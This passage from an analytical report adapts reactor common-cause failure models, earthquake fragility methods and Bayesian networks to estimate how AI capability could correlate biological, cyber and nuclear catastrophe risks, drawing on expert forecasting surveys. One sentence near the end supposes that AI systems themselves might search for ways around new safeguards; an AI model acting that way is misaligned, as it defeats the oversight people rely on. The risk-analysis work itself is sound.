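The marginal probabilities already include every cause, so the analyst has to subtract the shock's probability from each. That leaves about 0.825% for a biological catastrophe from other causes, 2.925% for cyber and 0.675% for nuclear. If these remaining risks are independent, the chance of all three catastrophes in one year is just over 0.075%, about 370 times the figure under full independence. Nearly all of that chance comes from the shock. The chance of at least one catastrophe falls slightly, from 4.59% to 4.45%,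 because more of the catastrophes occur in the same year.

If the original estimates had left out the shock, the analyst would have to add it instead of subtracting it, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise to 4.67%. The direction of the change therefore depends on whether the experts included the shock in their marginal probabilities.

This calculation also shows why a single beta factor doesn't fit the three catastrophes. The shock accounts for 10% of the nuclear probability, 8.3% of the biological one and 2.5% of the cyber one. If an analyst applied a beta factor of 10% to all three, the same shock would need three different probabilities: 0.075% for the nuclear catastrophe, 0.09% for the biological one and 0.3% for the cyber one.

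### Formulas for unequal components

Some versions of these models don't treat all components alike. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* gives each coupling factor its own group. In their example, pumps 1 and 2 have the same maintenance team and room, while pumps 1 and 3 have only an installation procedure in common. The first pair shares 3.9% of its failure probability, the second pair shares about 0.1%, and pumps 2 and 3 share nothing. The same approach could put numbers on the overlapping groups suggested earlier for AI.

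Shock models can be uneven too. *System reliability analysis considering fatal and non-fatal shocks* (2009) describes a model in which a non-fatal shock can affect each component with a different probability. In the running example, the shock might be the theft and public release of a very capable model's weights, with a 1% chance each year. Suppose that in a year when this happens, the chance of a biological catastrophe is 20%, of a cyber one 50% and of a nuclear one 5%. These figures are also invented. If the catastrophes are independent once we know whether the theft has happened, and the marginal probabilities stay fixed, the results are:

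| Result in one year | Independent | Lethal shock | Uneven shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0002% | 0.075% | 0.005% |
| At least two | 0.056% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| At least one | 4.59% | 4.45% | 4.48% |

Under the uneven shock, all three catastrophes occur together much less often than under the lethal shock, but two or more occur together somewhat more often. In most years with at least two catastrophes, the two are biological and cyber, so a government that prepared only for all three together would miss the most common combination.

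These versions account for the differences between the catastrophes, but they need more data than the simpler ones. The lethal shock needed one new number, while the uneven shock needed four. O'Connor and Mosleh accept that their model has most of the problems of the alpha-factor model, including the assumption that a ratio measured in one set of equipment applies to another.

### Why a beta factor for AI would mislead

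If a report on AI risk gave a beta factor of 0.1, a group of experts would have chosen the number, because there are no catastrophes of this kind to count. A reader who knew the term would assume instead that somebody had counted failures and found that one in ten was shared.

For AI, there is no comparable group of worldwide catastrophes from which to estimate a beta factor, and a ratio taken from pumps would be no guide to epidemics and wars. The NRC handbook does say that a beta factor can be useful when information about common-cause failures is limited, which arguably describes AI exactly. But an analyst studying a new kind of generator can start from the record for similar equipment. The reactor figures also contain a good deal of judgement, as the generator treated as 10% failed shows, but the analysts used that judgement to weigh a few events in a record of about 180 failures.

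AI incidents may be a poor substitute. Analysts could code cases of misuse, such as those Anthropic reported in September 2026, and count how many involved more than one domain, but the pattern in failed or minor attempts may differ from the pattern in catastrophes. A company that finds one abuse of its model will probably also look for others, which would bias the count in the same way as staggered testing does.

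Even a good record of AI incidents would soon be out of date. The next NRC update will use data from 2011 to 2025, which is reasonable for pumps, since they change slowly. An equally long record for AI would begin years before anyone could ask a chatbot for help with a virus or an intrusion. Developers also change their safeguards after each serious incident, so the record would partly reflect weaknesses that no longer exist.

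Leaving out the dependence amounts to assuming it is zero. Analysts can instead include an estimate, describe it as a judgement, say who made it and what they assumed about AI, and give a range.

### What remains useful

The procedure transfers to AI better than the parameters do. The 2021 report by Ma and colleagues summarises the four stages that American analysts have followed since 1988: build a model of how the system fails, identify the groups that could share a cause, choose a formula and analyse the data, then calculate and interpret the results. For AI, only the third stage lacks its usual inputs. The second stage, the search for coupling factors, can lead directly to a safety measure. For example, a company that finds that one stolen password would expose all its models can fix the problem without knowing β.

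A rule for interpreting near misses could also apply to AI incidents. When one pump fails, the NRC doesn't let analysts lower the chance of a shared failure just because the other pumps then pass a test. Even a serious shared weakness usually leaves some pumps working, so a passed test is weak evidence that the weakness is absent. Similarly, after an AI-assisted cyberattack, investigators could ask whether the same gap in the safeguards would have helped someone trying to start an epidemic, even if nobody had tried.

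The formulas can also show whether the size of the dependence matters for a given decision. In the running example, even a lethal shock with its upper-limit probability of 0.75% would leave the chance of at least one catastrophe at about 3.1%. Someone who needs only a rough figure for that chance could reasonably do without a more precise estimate of the dependence, but an emergency planner deciding whether to prepare for all three catastrophes at once would need one.

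## Modelling AI capability as a condition all three risks share

A beta factor describes how often failures coincide but not why. The alternative is to model the shared cause explicitly, which here is AI capability. The analyst lists the states AI capability could be in, gives each a probability, and estimates the chance of a biological, a cyber and a nuclear catastrophe separately in each state.

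If B, C and N are the three catastrophes and a is an AI condition, the chance of all three in a year is:

P(B, C and N) = Σ P(a) × P(B | a) × P(C | a) × P(N | a)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means that the analyst works out the product for each condition and adds the results. The chance of at least one catastrophe comes from the chances that each does not happen:

P(at least one) = 1 − Σ P(a) × [1 − P(B | a)] × [1 − P(C | a)] × [1 − P(N | a)]

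Multiplying the three risks within each condition is correct only if they are conditionally independent, meaning independent once the condition is fixed. This is a weaker assumption than outright independence. If we don't know whether AI is in the severe condition, news of a biological catastrophe is evidence that it is, so we should worry more about a cyber one. Under conditional independence, if we already knew that AI was in the severe condition, the same news should not change our estimate of the cyber risk.

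### One year in the running example

The running example has two equally likely AI conditions, ordinary and severe, so each result for the shared condition is the average of the figures for those two.

| Result in one year | Ordinary | Severe | Shared condition | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 1.79% | 7.36% | 4.58% | 4.59% |
| At least two | 0.0095% | 0.14% | 0.074% | 0.056% |
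| All three | 0.000015% | 0.00075% | 0.0004% | 0.0002% |

The shared condition makes all three catastrophes about 1.9 times as likely to happen in the same year as they would be if they were independent. The chance of at least one hardly changes. The lethal shock in the previous section made all three happening in the same year about 370 times as likely.

With two equally likely conditions, the effect could not be much larger than this. Even if the ordinary condition carried no risk and the severe one carried twice the average, the probability of all three catastrophes occurring would be only four times what it is under independence. A rarer condition with much higher risks could have a larger effect.

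### Cascades and other leftover links

Some links between the catastrophes remain even when the AI condition is known. If a cyberattack on a missile-warning system leads to a nuclear launch, the cyber catastrophe raises the nuclear risk in either condition. The analyst can include this by making the nuclear risk depend on the cyber catastrophe as well:

P(B, C and N) = Σ P(a) × P(B | a) × P(C | a) × P(N | a and C)

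Suppose that 2% of cyber catastrophes lead to a nuclear one (an invented figure), and that the nuclear estimates in the running example already include wars that start this way. The chance of a cyber and a nuclear catastrophe in the same year is then 0.084%, compared with 0.028% without the cascade and 0.023% under full independence. The shared AI condition therefore raises the chance of this pair by about a fifth, and the cascade then triples it. An analyst who cares about this pair should probably spend more time on the cascade than on the AI condition.

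If the nuclear estimates had left these wars out, adding them would raise the nuclear risk from 0.75% to 0.81%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would stay at 4.58%, because every added war falls in a year that already has a cyber catastrophe.

International tension is another link that remains at any given level of AI capability, since it could raise both cyber and nuclear risk. Links can also be negative. Attackers who can't get past the safeguards on biology might turn to cyberattacks instead, which would make biological and cyber catastrophes less likely to coincide.

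Broad conditions hide further dependence between the risks. Suppose "severe" covers two equally likely states, one with a 0.5% biological risk and a 2% cyber risk, the other with 2.5% and 8%. The averages are still 1.5% and 5%, but the chance of both catastrophes in the severe condition is 0.105%, which is 40% higher than the 0.075% found by multiplying the averages. Splitting the condition in two would fix this, but someone would have to estimate both risks in each state.

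### How reactor analysts model earthquakes

Earthquake assessments of nuclear plants have the same structure. An earthquake shakes every pump and tank on the site at once, so analysts can't treat the failures as independent. They start with a hazard curve, which gives how often per year ground motion is expected to exceed each level. They usually measure ground motion by its peak acceleration, as a multiple of gravity (g). Each component has a fragility curve, which gives its chance of failing at each level.

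Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)*, explain how analysts combine the two. They work out the chance of an accident at one level of ground motion, multiply it by the frequency of that level, and add up the results over all levels. For two components that are independent at a given level, the calculation is:

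Frequency of losing both = Σ (frequency of ground motion a) × F₁(a) × F₂(a)

F₁ and F₂ are the two fragilities. In practice analysts use an integral, because ground motion varies continuously.

The same steps apply to AI:

| Earthquake assessment | AI model |
|---|---|
| Level of ground motion | AI condition |
| Hazard curve | Probability of each AI condition |
| Fragility of each component | Chance of each catastrophe in that condition |
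| Links between fragilities at the same ground motion | Cascades, tension and other leftover links |
| Sum over all levels of ground motion | Sum over all AI conditions |

An earthquake is an imperfect analogy for an AI condition. Seismologists can measure ground motion and have records of past earthquakes, whereas an AI condition combines capability, access and safeguards, which have no common scale. An earthquake is also sudden, while a lasting AI condition is more like the damp in the pump room.

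### Why an earthquake creates more coincidence

Budnitz and colleagues give an example of a component with an even chance of surviving ground motion of 1.27 g. It fails about 16% of the time at 0.85 g and 96% of the time at 2.5 g. If two such components fail independently at each level of ground motion, both fail 2.5% of the time at 0.85 g and 91% of the time at 2.5 g.

At one example site, a given component would fail in an earthquake about once in 23 million years, and two such components would both fail about once in 78 million. So when one fails, the other also fails about 30% of the time, even though the calculation treats their failures as independent at any given level of ground motion. Multiplying their yearly failure probabilities would have put the loss of both at about once in 500 trillion years. The shared earthquake therefore makes a double failure millions of times more likely,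 whereas the AI condition made it less than twice as likely that all three catastrophes would occur.

This is because a strong enough earthquake breaks almost everything, whereas each catastrophe remains unlikely even in the severe AI condition. The cyber risk is 1% in one condition and 5% in the other, so in a year with a biological catastrophe it must be between 1% and 5%, however closely both risks follow AI. In the running example it is 4.3%. A factor that leaves every probability small can't make catastrophes coincide often, because that would require at least one of them to be likely whenever another occurred.

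A year with at least one catastrophe is still about four times as likely in the severe condition as in the ordinary one. But this is an increase in the overall level of risk, so a government worried about it should try to lower each risk rather than prepare mainly for all three at once.

### Components that fail together in the same earthquake

Two tanks can be linked in ways that ground motion doesn't capture. They might stand in the same building, which amplifies the shaking for both, or have the same weakness in their bolts. Analysts have usually followed a rule of thumb from the 1980s, which assumes that identical components standing side by side all fail together and treats all others as independent.

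Budnitz and colleagues recommend a more gradual approach, the Reed-McCann method, which John Reed, Martin McCann and others published in 1985. The analyst divides the uncertainty about each component's strength into a part that the components share and a part that they don't. In one example, either of two identical water tanks is enough, and each has an even chance of surviving 0.7 g. The uncertainty about the strength of each tank has a spread of 0.30 on a logarithmic scale, of which the tanks share 0.15. Spreads combine as squares, so the separate part is:

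√(0.30² − 0.15²) ≈ 0.26

Within each level of ground motion, the analyst applies the same conditional formula to the random variation between earthquakes. For each possible value of the shared part of that variation, the two tanks fail independently, so the analyst multiplies their chances of failing and then averages the products over all the values.

This method gives a frequency of 1.9 per million years for the tanks failing together. The figure would be 1.6 if their failures were independent at each level of ground motion and 3.8 if they always failed together. In another example, with three identical components side by side, the rule of thumb overstates the frequency of losing all three by a factor of 3.6. For three different components side by side, it understates that frequency by a third.

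These figures are less exact than they look. In a sensitivity test on the tanks, increasing the shared part of the random variation lowered the frequency of a double failure, when it should have raised it. This is probably because the example used only ten samples. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026), in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis*, repeated the tank example and found that the results became stable only with 30 or more samples.

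They also applied the method to a case where any one failure disables the equipment, which is closer to the question of whether at least one catastrophe will happen. One part of a steam generator's supports had an even chance of surviving 1.35 g, and another had an even chance of surviving 1.36 g. If the two parts always failed together, the supports as a whole would have an even chance of surviving 1.35 g. With partial dependence, that figure fell to 1.23 g, so assuming full dependence understated the risk, as it did for the Korean reactors.

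The method still depends on judgement about how much the components share. Budnitz and colleagues had hoped to estimate this from earthquake records and shaking-table tests, but neither was much use. Most of the tests stopped before anything broke, and the few that continued usually involved a single item. The trials of AI in biology have a similar limitation. They measured steps far short of a catastrophe, and only in one domain, so they could not show whether success there is correlated with success in another.

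### When the safeguards are in the same earthquake

An earthquake can create an emergency and also break the equipment for dealing with it. Strong shaking usually cuts grid power, so a nuclear plant needs its diesel generators, but the same shaking may break the generators or the pumps that cool them. Budnitz and colleagues note that emergency plans often rely on equipment that was not designed to survive an earthquake. Analysts therefore have to model each safety system as more likely to fail as ground motion increases.

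AI could affect safeguards in a similar way. An AI-designed DNA sequence might get past a supplier's screening, and a large number of AI-discovered software flaws could force companies to install patches before testing them properly. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery, so damage to them could weaken both.

Unlike an earthquake, which can only damage pumps, AI can also improve safeguards. It may hardly change others. For example, a rule that a human must authorise a nuclear launch works much the same way however capable AI becomes, although the human may receive worse advice. An analyst therefore has to estimate AI's effect on each safeguard separately.

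Weaker safeguards could account for the whole difference in biological risk between the two conditions. Suppose that in 3% of years someone makes an attempt that will cause a biological catastrophe unless a safeguard stops it. If the safeguard fails 10% of the time in the ordinary condition and 50% of the time in the severe one, the biological risks are 0.3% and 1.5%, as in the running example. The risks would be the same if the safeguard failed 10% of the time in both conditions but attempts were five times as common in the severe one. The calculation of coincidence gives the same result under either explanation, but the first calls for a better safeguard and the second for measures that deter or disarm attackers.

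### Twenty years with a lasting condition

A shared condition matters more over a longer period if it lasts. Suppose the starting condition lasts 20 years and the annual risks stay constant. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 30% in the ordinary condition and 78% in the severe one, an average of 54%. The chance that all three catastrophes happen within the 20 years is 0.1% in the ordinary condition and 3% in the severe one, an average of 1.6%.

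Over the 20 years, the separate chances are 16% for a biological catastrophe, 41% for a cyber one and 14% for a nuclear one. If the three catastrophes were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.9% and the chance of at least one would be 57%. The lasting condition therefore raises both the chance of all three catastrophes and the chance of none.

How long the condition lasts also affects the probabilities. If the condition were redrawn at random each year, good and bad years would tend to even out. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years would be 61%, and the chance of all three would be 1.1%. An analyst who repeats a one-year model 20 times assumes this yearly redraw, perhaps without noticing.

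Constant annual risks are a simplification in both cases, so the figures show only how much the persistence of the condition can matter.

### Correlation in the world and in our ignorance

The two AI conditions could represent either of two kinds of uncertainty. They might describe how AI will develop next year, which is not yet determined. Or AI may already be in one of the two conditions, and we don't know which because the evidence on how much it helps attackers is poor. In that case, the catastrophes could be independent even though our estimates of them are correlated. If we have underestimated how much AI helps people who want to start an epidemic, we have probably underestimated how much it helps hackers too.

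Reactor analysts call this state-of-knowledge correlation. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, explains that it arises when analysts use the same data to estimate the failure rates of similar components, because an error in the data then affects all the estimates. Suppose two pumps of the same type have the same failure rate, and the analyst thinks it equally likely to be one or three in 1,000 demands. The chance that both pumps fail is then the average of one in a million and nine in a million, which is five in a million. Squaring the average rate of two in 1,000 would give only four in a million.

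Choi reports that ignoring this correlation usually makes little difference to the estimate of a reactor's total risk. Many different failures contribute to that risk, and data from the plant itself reduce the reliance on shared estimates. Neither reason applies well here, because there are only three catastrophes and a forecaster's estimates for all of them may rest on the same beliefs about AI.

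Both kinds of correlation give the same 0.0004% chance of all three catastrophes in one year, but they can be addressed in different ways. If research established that AI was already in the ordinary condition, our estimate of the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall from 4.58% to 1.79% without the world becoming any safer, whereas better safeguards could make the world safer even if nobody's estimate changed. Ignorance also tends to persist, and if AI stays in one of the two conditions, the 20-year figures for a lasting condition apply even though the catastrophes don't influence one another.

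Earthquake analysts separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In the tank example, the spread of 0.30 represented ignorance about how strong the tanks were, and a spread of 0.20 represented random variation between earthquakes. More study of the tanks could reduce only the first.

In its guidance, the NRC distinguishes uncertainty about a model's inputs from uncertainty about its assumptions and about what it leaves out. It recommends recalculating the result under alternative assumptions to see whether the decision would change. Using only two AI conditions is an assumption, so widening the range for the biological risk would not show whether two are enough.

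### Several causes at once

A Bayesian network can represent several shared causes. It is a diagram in which each node stands for an event or condition, and an arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. The model used so far is a simple network, with arrows from the AI condition to each of the three catastrophes. A cascade adds an arrow from the cyber catastrophe to the nuclear one. International tension would be a new node with arrows to the cyber and nuclear catastrophes, and perhaps to the AI condition, since rivalry could lead developers to shorten their safety tests.

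Kelly, Shen and colleagues (2010), in *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment*, proposed such networks for reactors. In their example, poor maintenance causes one diesel generator to fail through a broken valve part and could cause a second to fail in another way, so the failures would have a common cause despite their different mechanisms. AI might similarly contribute to an epidemic by helping someone in a laboratory and to a nuclear war by misreading a radar signal. Kelly and colleagues also noted that standard formulas cover only one group of similar components, but a cause such as poor maintenance can affect several systems.

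The tables soon become too large to fill in. Kelly and colleagues considered nine causes of generator failure, each either present or absent, which would need a table of 512 probabilities for each generator. They shortened it with a "noisy-OR" rule, which treats each cause as a separate chance of failure:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₀ covers causes outside the network, and the other terms cover the named causes that are present. The analyst then needs only one probability per cause, plus p₀.

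The noisy-OR rule would fit AI poorly because it would treat capability and access as separate dangers, when the effect of each depends on the other. A very capable system adds little to the risk of misuse if no attacker can reach it, and a weak system adds little even if anyone can download it. Without the rule, the analyst would need a probability of each catastrophe for every combination of capability, access, safeguards and tension. With two levels of each factor, there are 16 combinations, so three catastrophes would need 48 conditional probabilities before the analyst added any cascades.

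Even reactor records provide little data for each cause, as the causal alpha-factor estimates showed. The evidence on AI can probably support only a network with a few nodes, though drawing a larger one could still help experts find links they had missed.

Analysts can also use a network to reason backward from events to causes. In the running example, a biological catastrophe would raise the probability of the severe condition from 50% to 83%:

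(0.5 × 1.5%) ÷ 0.9% ≈ 83%

The chance of a cyber catastrophe in the same year would then rise from 3% to 4.3%. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes software that offers three ways to treat the remaining components after one has failed: leave their shared-failure probabilities unchanged, raise them, or assume that the shared failure has happened. The second option is closest to the calculation here. But the update should depend on what investigators find. If the people who started the epidemic had not used AI, their success would be much weaker evidence about the AI condition.

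### Existing models of AI risk

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a general method for assessing the risks of an AI system. Assessors start with the system's features, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the actions it can take. They trace how each feature could lead to harm, then estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm in broad bands. A workbook combines these estimates into a report card with an overall level of risk. The method accounts for interactions by following how harms spread and grow through connected parts of society. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that several AI systems acting together can create risks that are hard to predict from each system alone.

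Starting from features makes shared causes easier to see, because one capability may start several pathways. The broad bands suit a subject with so little data, but they limit what an assessor can learn about dependence. The shared condition in the running example makes all three catastrophes 1.9 times as likely, so if each band covers a factor of ten, the result could easily stay in the same band. The lethal shock would move it up two or three bands.

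Sienicki and Sienicki also trace pathways from AI to catastrophe, but they do not estimate the probability of extinction. They object to combining all the pathways in one equation because misuse, accidents and loss of control have different causes and may need different safeguards. The conditional formula has a separate estimate for each catastrophe, which partly addresses this objection. However, each estimate still combines several mechanisms, as the example of the failing safeguard showed.

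Neither work is a ready-made model of biological, cyber and nuclear catastrophe with AI as the shared cause. The calculations for the running example apply the earthquake method to invented numbers, and the method may fit less well as AI systems become more independent. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing modern AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Attackers, and perhaps AI systems themselves, can look for a way around a new safeguard, whereas the ground does not respond to a stronger pump. The conditional risks in a model of AI risk may therefore change when people act on it.

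## Finding numbers when there is no record of failures

With two AI conditions, the conditional model needs at least seven numbers: the probability of the severe condition, and the probability of each of the three catastrophes in each condition. If the catastrophes remain linked within a condition, the model needs up to eight more, for each pair and for all three together in each condition. No historical record contains these numbers, so they have to come from people's judgement.

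Reactor analysts have a milder version of this problem, because a single plant rarely has enough shared failures to base an estimate on. NUREG/CR-5485 advises them to use events from other plants and to judge how plausibly each one could have happened at the plant they are studying. AI risk analysts can use only smaller or loosely similar events.

### Why an ordinary forecast is not enough

Most forecasts of catastrophe are unconditional. The forecaster considers the ways AI might develop, weighs them and gives one number. For a biological catastrophe in the running example, that number is made up of:

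P(B) = P(severe) × P(B | severe) + P(ordinary) × P(B | ordinary)

People with very different beliefs can give the same overall risk estimate. Suppose two forecasters both put the annual risk at 0.9%. The first thinks the severe condition has a 60% chance but would raise the risk only from 0.6%, its level in the ordinary condition, to 1.1%. The second gives the severe condition a 10% chance but thinks it would raise the risk from 0.5% to 4.5%. If we then learn that AI is in the severe condition, the first estimate rises to 1.1% and the second to 4.5%.

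Unconditional forecasts don't show how often catastrophes would coincide either. With the marginal probabilities in the running example, the chance of a biological and a cyber catastrophe in the same year is 0.027% if AI affects neither. It is 0.039% with the example's conditional risks, and would be 0.054% if all the risk came from the severe condition. A forecaster who gave only the two marginals could believe any of these three figures.

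### The biological study of 2025

The biological figures in the running example come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They then re-estimated this chance under 13 scenarios about what language models could do.

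The median expert's estimate was 0.3% at first, and rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems in virology experiments. Several other capabilities had similar effects. These increases can't be added together, since a model that passes one test will probably pass others.

If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the experts' median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and guarded against jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals), and if the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the increase from AI.

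The Forecasting Research Institute reports similar results for the generalist forecasters, but people within each group can disagree widely even when the groups' medians are similar. The institute's published intervals show the uncertainty in the experts' median, and individual estimates can lie far outside them.

The running example changes the meaning of one of these figures. It uses 0.3% as the risk in the ordinary condition, but the experts gave 0.3% as their unconditional estimate, which already allows for some chance that AI would reach the stated capabilities. For a single expert who gave both medians, the formula above limits how likely the capability could be:

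P(capability) ≤ 0.3% ÷ 1.5% = 20%

If that expert thought the capability had a 10% chance, the risk without it would be about 0.17%. If the chance were 50%, as in the running example, the unconditional risk would have to be at least 0.75%. Medians from a group needn't fit together this way, because the expert who gives the median answer to one question may not give it to another. Even so, an analyst who wants the risk in the ordinary condition has to ask experts for it.

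The condition had already been met. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched them in April 2025, when the institute ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. AI had probably also reached a second of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

If the conditional estimates were right, the experts should have raised their forecasts to about 1.5%, unless they also learned something reassuring, such as that safeguards had improved. A later survey suggests that people did not raise their forecasts that much.

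### A follow-up with a laboratory trial

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before and after the results of the trial with 153 novices. Before the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as in the earlier study, although o3 had already matched the virologists. The definition of a large outbreak was also slightly broader, since it counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

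One possible reason for this is that these were not all the same people, and some may not have known about the test result. Another is that "AI matches top virologists" sounds more alarming as a hypothetical than it does after a model has done it and no epidemic has followed. Conditional estimates are therefore less stable than they look, especially when the condition is an exam score rather than something people have done with AI's help.

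Individual forecasters in the survey also disagreed widely. A quarter of the forecasts were 0.005% or lower, and a quarter were at or above 1%, which is 200 times as high.

The forecasters expected AI to help the novices much more than it did. Their median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The superforecasters' prediction of 16% was closer than the virologists' 40%. Three months later, 65 of the original 77 respondents estimated the outbreak risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

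Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for estimates conditional on the results of a future trial. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the median estimate was 0.7%. If half of those with AI succeeded, it was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that experts in the earlier study gave if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. But the forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A single unconditional estimate would not have shown that they considered high success rates both serious and unlikely.

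### Building an estimate from the number of attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks the risk into parts instead of estimating it directly. The model covers only attacks by individuals or very small groups. It estimates how many people have different levels of training, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, and what share of those could also obtain the materials and avoid being stopped. It then estimates how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

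Righetti estimates these inputs partly from related events, as reactor analysts do. One database lists 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon, of which 10 succeeded. To estimate how often someone would try to start an epidemic, Righetti looks at past cases of bioterrorism and at rarer kinds of violence, including plots to assassinate American presidents. These comparisons give rates that differ by a factor of ten, and Righetti thinks this input will be especially hard to improve.

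The AI condition requires a trial to find that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to synthesise influenza, and a panel of judges to rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. In that condition, and without new safeguards, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The risk grows less than the number of capable people because most of the added people are outside laboratory biology, and Righetti expects a smaller share of them to try.

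The 90% ranges are wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without the new capabilities and 0.15% to 13% with them. But the ratio between paired estimates can be better known than either estimate alone, because many of the same uncertain inputs affect both. If Righetti had overestimated everyone's willingness to attack by a factor of ten, for example, both probabilities would be ten times too high and AI would still multiply the risk by about seven.

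Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6% respectively. These are close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had read a draft of the model before estimating, and some of their 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures, 0.3% and 1.5%, are higher, as expected, because they also cover states, larger groups and accidents. Together, the two sets of figures would mean that lone attackers account for half of the risk before AI reaches the stated capabilities and two-thirds afterwards. This comparison is rough because the conditions differ. The estimates are also not independent, since Righetti used data from the institute's survey and drew the superforecaster reviewers from its participants.

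Righetti's reviewers pointed out that success at one step of the model is linked to success at another. Someone skilled and determined enough to make a virus is probably also better than average at avoiding the police. Multiplying the general population's success rates for the two steps would therefore understate the risk, so Righetti raised the rate of avoiding the police for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory. Ability and willingness may be linked as well, because people may be more likely to attempt an attack if they think AI will help them succeed.

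### Cyber estimates

The nearest cyber equivalent is Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026). A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself. The study covers worms that destroy or lock up data, such as NotPetya and the less costly WannaCry, both from 2017. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of these worms could have done about $100 billion of damage, the threshold in the running example.

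A small group of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters took part in the survey, with 17 to 21 people answering in each round. In one scenario, AI stopped improving. In the other, AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an "elite exploit" within three months, meaning a way into widely used software that gives the attacker extensive control and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. Unless told otherwise, respondents assumed that the AI models were free to download and had no safeguards.

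The new capability roughly tripled the median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, and raised the expected damage from all such worms two- to fivefold. The running example's fivefold increase in cyber risk is therefore at the high end, although worms are only one route to a cyber catastrophe and the survey's damage threshold was a tenth of the example's.

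This design suits a common-cause model better than the biological study's does because the comparison scenario excludes further AI progress. The condition also covers access and safeguards, not just capability. But AI progress may have overtaken it too. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model made rapid gains in writing exploits in 2026. They did not think their condition had been met, since no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was public, but they could not rule out that a version without those safeguards would meet it.

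*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) links cyber risk to AI test scores. For each of nine kinds of attack, it estimates the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage. The estimates depend on the hardest task that AI can complete on one of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general procedure, which begins with the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI.

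In seven of the nine models, the AI of 2025 raised expected damage above that starting point. Expected damage was significantly higher still if AI could complete all the benchmark tasks. The results are averages for attacks such as ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, so they can't be used to estimate the chance of a single attack doing $100 billion of damage. Murray and colleagues also advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

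Their structure could still be useful. It is a Bayesian network in which a benchmark score affects every later stage of the attack, much as the AI condition affects every catastrophe. Researchers can enter a new model's score without running another survey. The weak point is the link between a score and what AI can do in a real attack. For example, neither benchmark measures how well AI can trick an employee into handing over a password, so the experts had to infer this from tests of technical skill.

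A very large attack may also be larger than any in the existing data. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on catastrophic attacks on the American power grid. Such an attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for about a week, which is roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

### Nuclear estimates

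No one appears to have published an estimate of the chance of nuclear war given a stated level of AI capability, so the nuclear figures are the weakest in the running example.

Good unconditional forecasts exist. Open Nuclear Network (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, and the median participant spent nine hours on the questions. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, or about 0.25% a year if the risk is constant. The running example counts nuclear explosions that kill as few as 100,000 people, so its probability should be higher, but the survey gives no basis for estimating by how much.

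Respondents also considered how policies would affect the risk, so researchers can ask nuclear experts conditional questions. A future survey could add conditions about AI, but it would have to specify them carefully. A model that helps novices make viruses might have no effect on missile warning, whereas a less capable system could have a large effect if a nuclear state trusted it to interpret radar data.

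The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports a pilot study of how closely forecasters and experts agreed on the chance of nuclear use and on the chance of escalation afterwards. AI might make a first launch more likely by producing false warnings, and it could leave leaders less time to stop after a launch by speeding up the fighting. Asking experts about the two stages separately would show which effect they had in mind.

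The published estimates leave most of the model empty:

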